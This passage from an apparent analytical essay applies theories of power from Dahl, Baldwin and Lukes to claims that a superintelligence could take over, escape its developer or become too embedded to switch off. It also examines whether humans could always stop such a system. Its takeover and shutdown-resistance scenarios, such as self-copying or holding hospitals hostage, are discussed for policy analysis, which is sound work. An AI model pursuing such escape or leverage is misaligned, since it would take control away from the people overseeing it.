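| A state with a large lead in AI | the leaders of a nuclear-armed rival | the rival gives up its independence | whether the rival can still retaliate |
| An AI, or someone using one, that wants to kill everyone | laboratories, suppliers, health services | extinction | whether some people stay out of reach |
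| Many firms and agencies that each adopt AI | voters, workers, legislators | people can't take decisions back | whether anyone objects early enough |

Other people would choose other rows. The table leaves out the means, so it is compatible with the argument that nobody can say beforehand what means a superintelligence would use. An unforeseen way of killing everyone still belongs in the fourth row. The table could, however, miss an outcome that nobody has thought of.

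Guzzini warns that studying power in many small pieces can make it impossible to say who governs overall. This worry is serious here because an AI that had escaped its developer might go on to attempt some of the other outcomes. But five cases form only ten pairs, few enough for an analyst to work through.

A short list also exposes assumptions. Baldwin says that asking "power to get whom to do what?" of theories about the balance of power shows that they measure power by military force and treat winning wars as what matters most. People can debate whether that is wise only once it has been made explicit. Similarly, anyone who would delete the last row of the table is assuming that people will lose control only if somebody sets out to take it from them.

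### Power without an obvious issue or target

That last row is the hardest to describe in Dahl's terms, and his critics have long said that his approach misses this kind of power. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions in New Haven about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He looked at who got proposals adopted and found that the most influential people differed by issue. Bachrach and Baratz objected in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) that research on decisions overlooks *nondecision-making*, which means manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures so that only "safe" issues come up. Lukes added in 1974 that the powerful can also shape what people want, so that those people never think of complaining.

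Barnett and Duvall (2005), in *Power in International Politics*, distinguish four kinds of power. *Compulsory* power is one actor's direct control over another, as when someone points a gun and gives an order. *Institutional* power works indirectly through rules, which may keep favouring some countries long after the people who wrote them are gone. *Structural* power lies in relations such as master and slave, where neither position exists without the other and the two give people very different capacities. *Productive* power works through shared ideas and categories, such as "rogue state", that affect what kinds of actor there are and what they can do.

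Baldwin defends Dahl in *Misinterpreting Dahl on power* (2015) by separating the concept of power from the measures a researcher adopts for a particular project. He argues that Dahl's concept allows power to be indirect, long-term and hard to see. In his later essay on the debate, Baldwin points out that Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of the six measures in *Who Governs?*, and that Dahl had once shown how to derive some 14,000 types of influence. Lukes eventually accepted that Dahl's 1957 concept covers agenda-setting and the shaping of beliefs, but he thinks it is too broad to guide research.

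Both sides have a point. The scope of power can include keeping an item off an agenda or changing what somebody believes. Bachrach and Baratz themselves want scope and domain stated, and they warn against saying that a traffic policeman has power over a citizen when he may have it only over the citizen's driving. But a researcher who counts only votes and vetoes will miss power over agendas and beliefs, even though the concept covers it.

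Dahl's arithmetic can handle agendas. Imagine a city council that votes on options drawn up by an AI. One option would pass with probability 0.6 if it came to a vote. A human clerk would have listed it with probability 0.9, but the AI lists it with probability 0.1. The effect of using the AI on the option's chance of passing is

0.6 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06 − 0.54 = −0.48

The council might never lose a vote or receive a threat. The difficulty is practical, because somebody has to work out what the clerk would have listed.

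It is also hard to tell whether people who don't object have been manipulated. Lukes discussed steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, who put up with badly polluted air. Baldwin complains that Lukes kept assuming that cleaner air would not have eliminated any jobs. If it would have meant fewer jobs, the workers may have disliked the air and still preferred to keep the mill open. People who let AI systems run their public services without objecting might likewise have been misled by propaganda, or they might think they are getting a good bargain.

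Another possibility is that whoever benefits is merely lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness*, how much trying adds to that probability. An actor has more power the more opposition it could overcome. Suppose a company selling AI to governments has a 0.9 chance of light regulation if it does nothing and 0.95 if it lobbies. If the public turned against AI, those chances might fall to 0.1 and 0.15, or to 0.1 and 0.8. The company has more power in the second case, but while the public is friendly to AI, nobody can tell from the regulations which case applies.

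Keith Dowding, another theorist of power, argues that capitalists are "systematically lucky", because the way society is organized often gets them what they want without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians simply by doing business, since a government's chances of re-election depend on how firms behave. They think calling this luck makes a political arrangement look like fate. AI systems that ran much of an economy could constrain a government in the same way, without lobbying anyone or even having a view about it.

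Some gradual changes might have no identifiable actor behind them. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticizes Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate covert control from a general bias in how a community works. Baldwin says his approach can include unintended effects, but he concedes that power unrelated to human agency would require a different one. Even without an identifiable actor, an analyst can specify what people would lose. Guzzini quotes a saying that it makes little difference to the trampled grass whether the elephants above it are making love or war.

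Baldwin's account of dependence suggests how to do this. He argues that a country's dependence on imported oil is measured by what it would have to give up to go without the oil, not by what it pays for it. Buying sand or caviar creates no dependence, because sand is easy to get elsewhere and caviar is easy to do without. In this sense, a council depends on its AI if it has dismissed its clerks and can no longer read its own records, but not if it could go back to human clerks within a week. "Humans could gradually lose influence" might then become "by 2050, most national governments could not take back control of their budgets from AI systems without an economic collapse". The revised claim has a domain and a scope, and it doesn't imply that anyone seized power.

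Baldwin's broad concept of power has an advantage here. He notes that Barnett and Duvall's definition excludes persuasion and joint action by mutual agreement, which are two of the most likely ways for people to hand decisions to machines. Guzzini observes that narrow concepts of power make unintended harm look like bad luck, but that broad ones can suggest something can be done when it can't.

### Where the burden of proof lies

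Baldwin proposed that analysts start by assuming that power resources are specific to situations, and revise that assumption as evidence of fungibility comes in. Keohane and Nye also doubted that power is very fungible, but by Baldwin's account they took fungibility as their basic hypothesis and thought it important to understand the exceptions.

Baldwin offered his starting point as the most useful working assumption for the next decade, not as a claim about all resources at all times. He thought the choice of assumption depended partly on which mistakes were common, and in 1979 he saw many analysts who exaggerated fungibility and hardly any who exaggerated the importance of context. A field where different mistakes are common might need a different correction.

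A person's starting probability matters most when evidence is scarce. Suppose one person gives a probability of 0.1, and another 0.9, to the hypothesis that an ability that works on one kind of target usually works on others. Both then learn of a result that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. They should move to 0.25 and about 0.96, so they still disagree. After four independent results of this kind, they would be at 0.9 and above 0.99, and their disagreement would hardly matter. Students of international relations have centuries of wars and embargoes to learn from, but nobody has yet observed a superintelligence dealing with a government.

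For an agent with no close precedent, neither starting point seems right for every step of the argument. There is some evidence that ability in one technical field helps in others, and a superintelligence could use its research skill to acquire skills it lacked, so a sceptic who insists on separate proof for every new programming task asks too much. The step from skill to obedience is different, because whether soldiers follow an order depends on what they value. I would put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that skill will produce obedience, and on anyone who claims that a superintelligence could not learn a skill that people already have.

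The consequences of being wrong also matter. Courts ask the prosecution to prove guilt because they consider it worse to punish the innocent than to acquit the guilty. Drug regulators ask the manufacturer for evidence of safety because patients bear the risk. By the same reasoning, a company that wants to connect a powerful AI to a country's water supply should show that its operators could keep control. A government that wants to bomb a foreign data centre should show that the AI inside is dangerous enough to justify the risk of war. Both cases concern an AI's power, but the burden falls on different people because they propose different actions.

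### Preparing for the worst

Someone who fears extinction may lose patience with demands for detail. If a building might be on fire, people should leave before anyone knows which room the fire started in.

Baldwin criticized a similar argument about military budgets. Supporters of higher spending ask, "Why not prepare for the worst?", and tend to focus on what other countries could do more than on what those countries intend. But political resources are less flexible than a family's savings, so preparing for one contingency can leave a country weaker in another. Baldwin writes that "the worst may be the enemy of the bad!" A government that prepares only for the worst may spend heavily on an unlikely disaster and neglect a lesser but much likelier one.

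Precautions against one AI risk can increase another. Moving all advanced AI into one closely guarded government project might make it harder for an AI to escape, but it would also put the technology in the hands of a few officials who might misuse it. Letting AI systems respond to cyberattacks without waiting for human approval could stop a fast attacker, but it could also get people used to systems that act without approval.

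The obvious reply is that extinction is permanent, while people can recover from most other disasters. This changes the weighing a great deal. Say that the guarded project would cut the chance of extinction by an escaped AI from 0.03 to 0.02, but raise the chance of a temporary dictatorship from 0.05 to 0.15. If E is the badness of extinction and D that of the dictatorship, the project is worth having when

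0.01 × E > 0.10 × D

which means that extinction must be more than ten times as bad. Most people who worry about extinction think it is far worse than that, and they would accept the project even though it makes a disaster more likely overall.

The reply fails if the precaution moves the risk from one permanent loss to another. If rival states were so alarmed by the project that it raised the chance of extinction through war from 0.01 to 0.03, the total would go from about 0.04 to about 0.05. The severity of extinction could not then justify the project, because the project would make extinction more likely. A dictatorship that could never be overthrown would raise the same problem. We can't tell whether a precaution moves the risk in this way without asking who would respond to it and how, so we still have to specify the actors and targets that the appeal to caution was supposed to make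 unnecessary.

An unspecified danger does justify precautions that would help in many cases. More time and better information would help in nearly every case in the table. Better security for the computers that run advanced models, outside inspectors, and staff who can still run essential services by hand would help in several. Even delay can backfire, though, if only the most careful developers slow down.

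In *The concept of security*, Baldwin (1997) discusses a related warning from Arnold Wolfers, who wrote in 1952 that the phrase "national security" was not meaningless but, without specifications, left too much room for confusion to be a sound guide to policy. Baldwin adds that governments have used security to justify wars, huge shifts of resources and the suspension of civil liberties. He thinks most of his analysis also applies to the security of humanity. Anyone who asks for sacrifices to protect humanity from AI should therefore be ready to say which people and values the sacrifices would protect, and from what.

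### Sceptics have to fill in the blanks too

"Intelligence is not power" leaves out whom the power is over and what it can be used to do, just as "a superintelligence would be powerful" does. The claim is true of a physicist who wants to win an election, but much less convincing for an AI trying to break into a company's network, where technical skill may be nearly all it needs. Patel's examples support the claim about political authority, and a sceptic who uses them to dismiss every danger from AI has changed the scope without saying so.

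"Humans could always stop it" is an even stronger claim, because "always" covers every system, every setting and every stage of an attempt. A sceptic who makes it would have to rule out every realistic setting in which an AI could take over, whereas someone who says that an AI *might* take over needs only one. The sceptic could otherwise make a narrower claim, such as that a developer's engineers could shut down a model that runs in a single data centre and has not yet copied itself.

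The sceptic also makes a conversion assumption, that because people control the armies, the power stations and the chip factories, they must be able to stop an AI. Analysts reasoned the same way when they expected the United States to win in Vietnam because it had more resources. According to Lukes and Haglund, Dowding points out that groups can fail to secure their interests even when nobody opposes them, because they find it hard to act together. Ten governments might each prefer a worldwide shutdown and each wait for the others to go first.

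People may also have the means to stop something but be unwilling to accept the consequences. Bachrach and Baratz mention Indian protesters who sat on railway tracks in defiance of the British. The trains could have run them over, but the protesters knew that the British valued human life more than obedience. Similarly, a government's threat to switch off an AI that ran hospitals and food deliveries would be weak if everyone knew that thousands of patients would die as a result.

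A good sceptical argument would specify who would notice the danger, who would have the authority to act, what they would have to give up, and how much time they would have. Some such arguments may well succeed. For example, a model is probably easy to stop if it depends on one company's computers and the company could do without it for a month.

### A test for whether a claim is specific enough

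How much detail a claim about power needs depends on its use. Baldwin remarks that a government considering war gets little help from hearing that it would probably win most of fifty wars over the next century. It wants to know whether it would win this war against this enemy. A historian of the balance of power might find the general statement useful.

A claim about power is specific enough for a given use if no reasonable way of filling in its gaps would change what the user should do. The user can test this by first stating the decision, then completing the claim in two or three ways that its supporters might accept, varying the actor, the targets, the outcome, the time available and the opposition. If the decision changes, the user needs to ask only for the detail that changed it.

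| Claim | Use | Specific enough? | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence might take over | deciding whether to fund any research on the danger | yes | |
| A superintelligence might take over | estimating the chance of extinction | no | whether people would survive the takeover |
| A superintelligence might take over | deciding whether an AI may run a power grid | no | what the operators could still do by hand, and how quickly |
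| Intelligence is not power | answering someone who thinks the cleverest person always rules | yes | |
| Humans could always stop it | deciding whether to stop monitoring a model | no | who would notice without the monitoring, and what they could do |

A claim can pass this test and still be false. Someone who is sure that no AI will ever threaten anyone would not fund the research, but they disagree about the evidence, and more detail about the actors and targets would not settle that disagreement.
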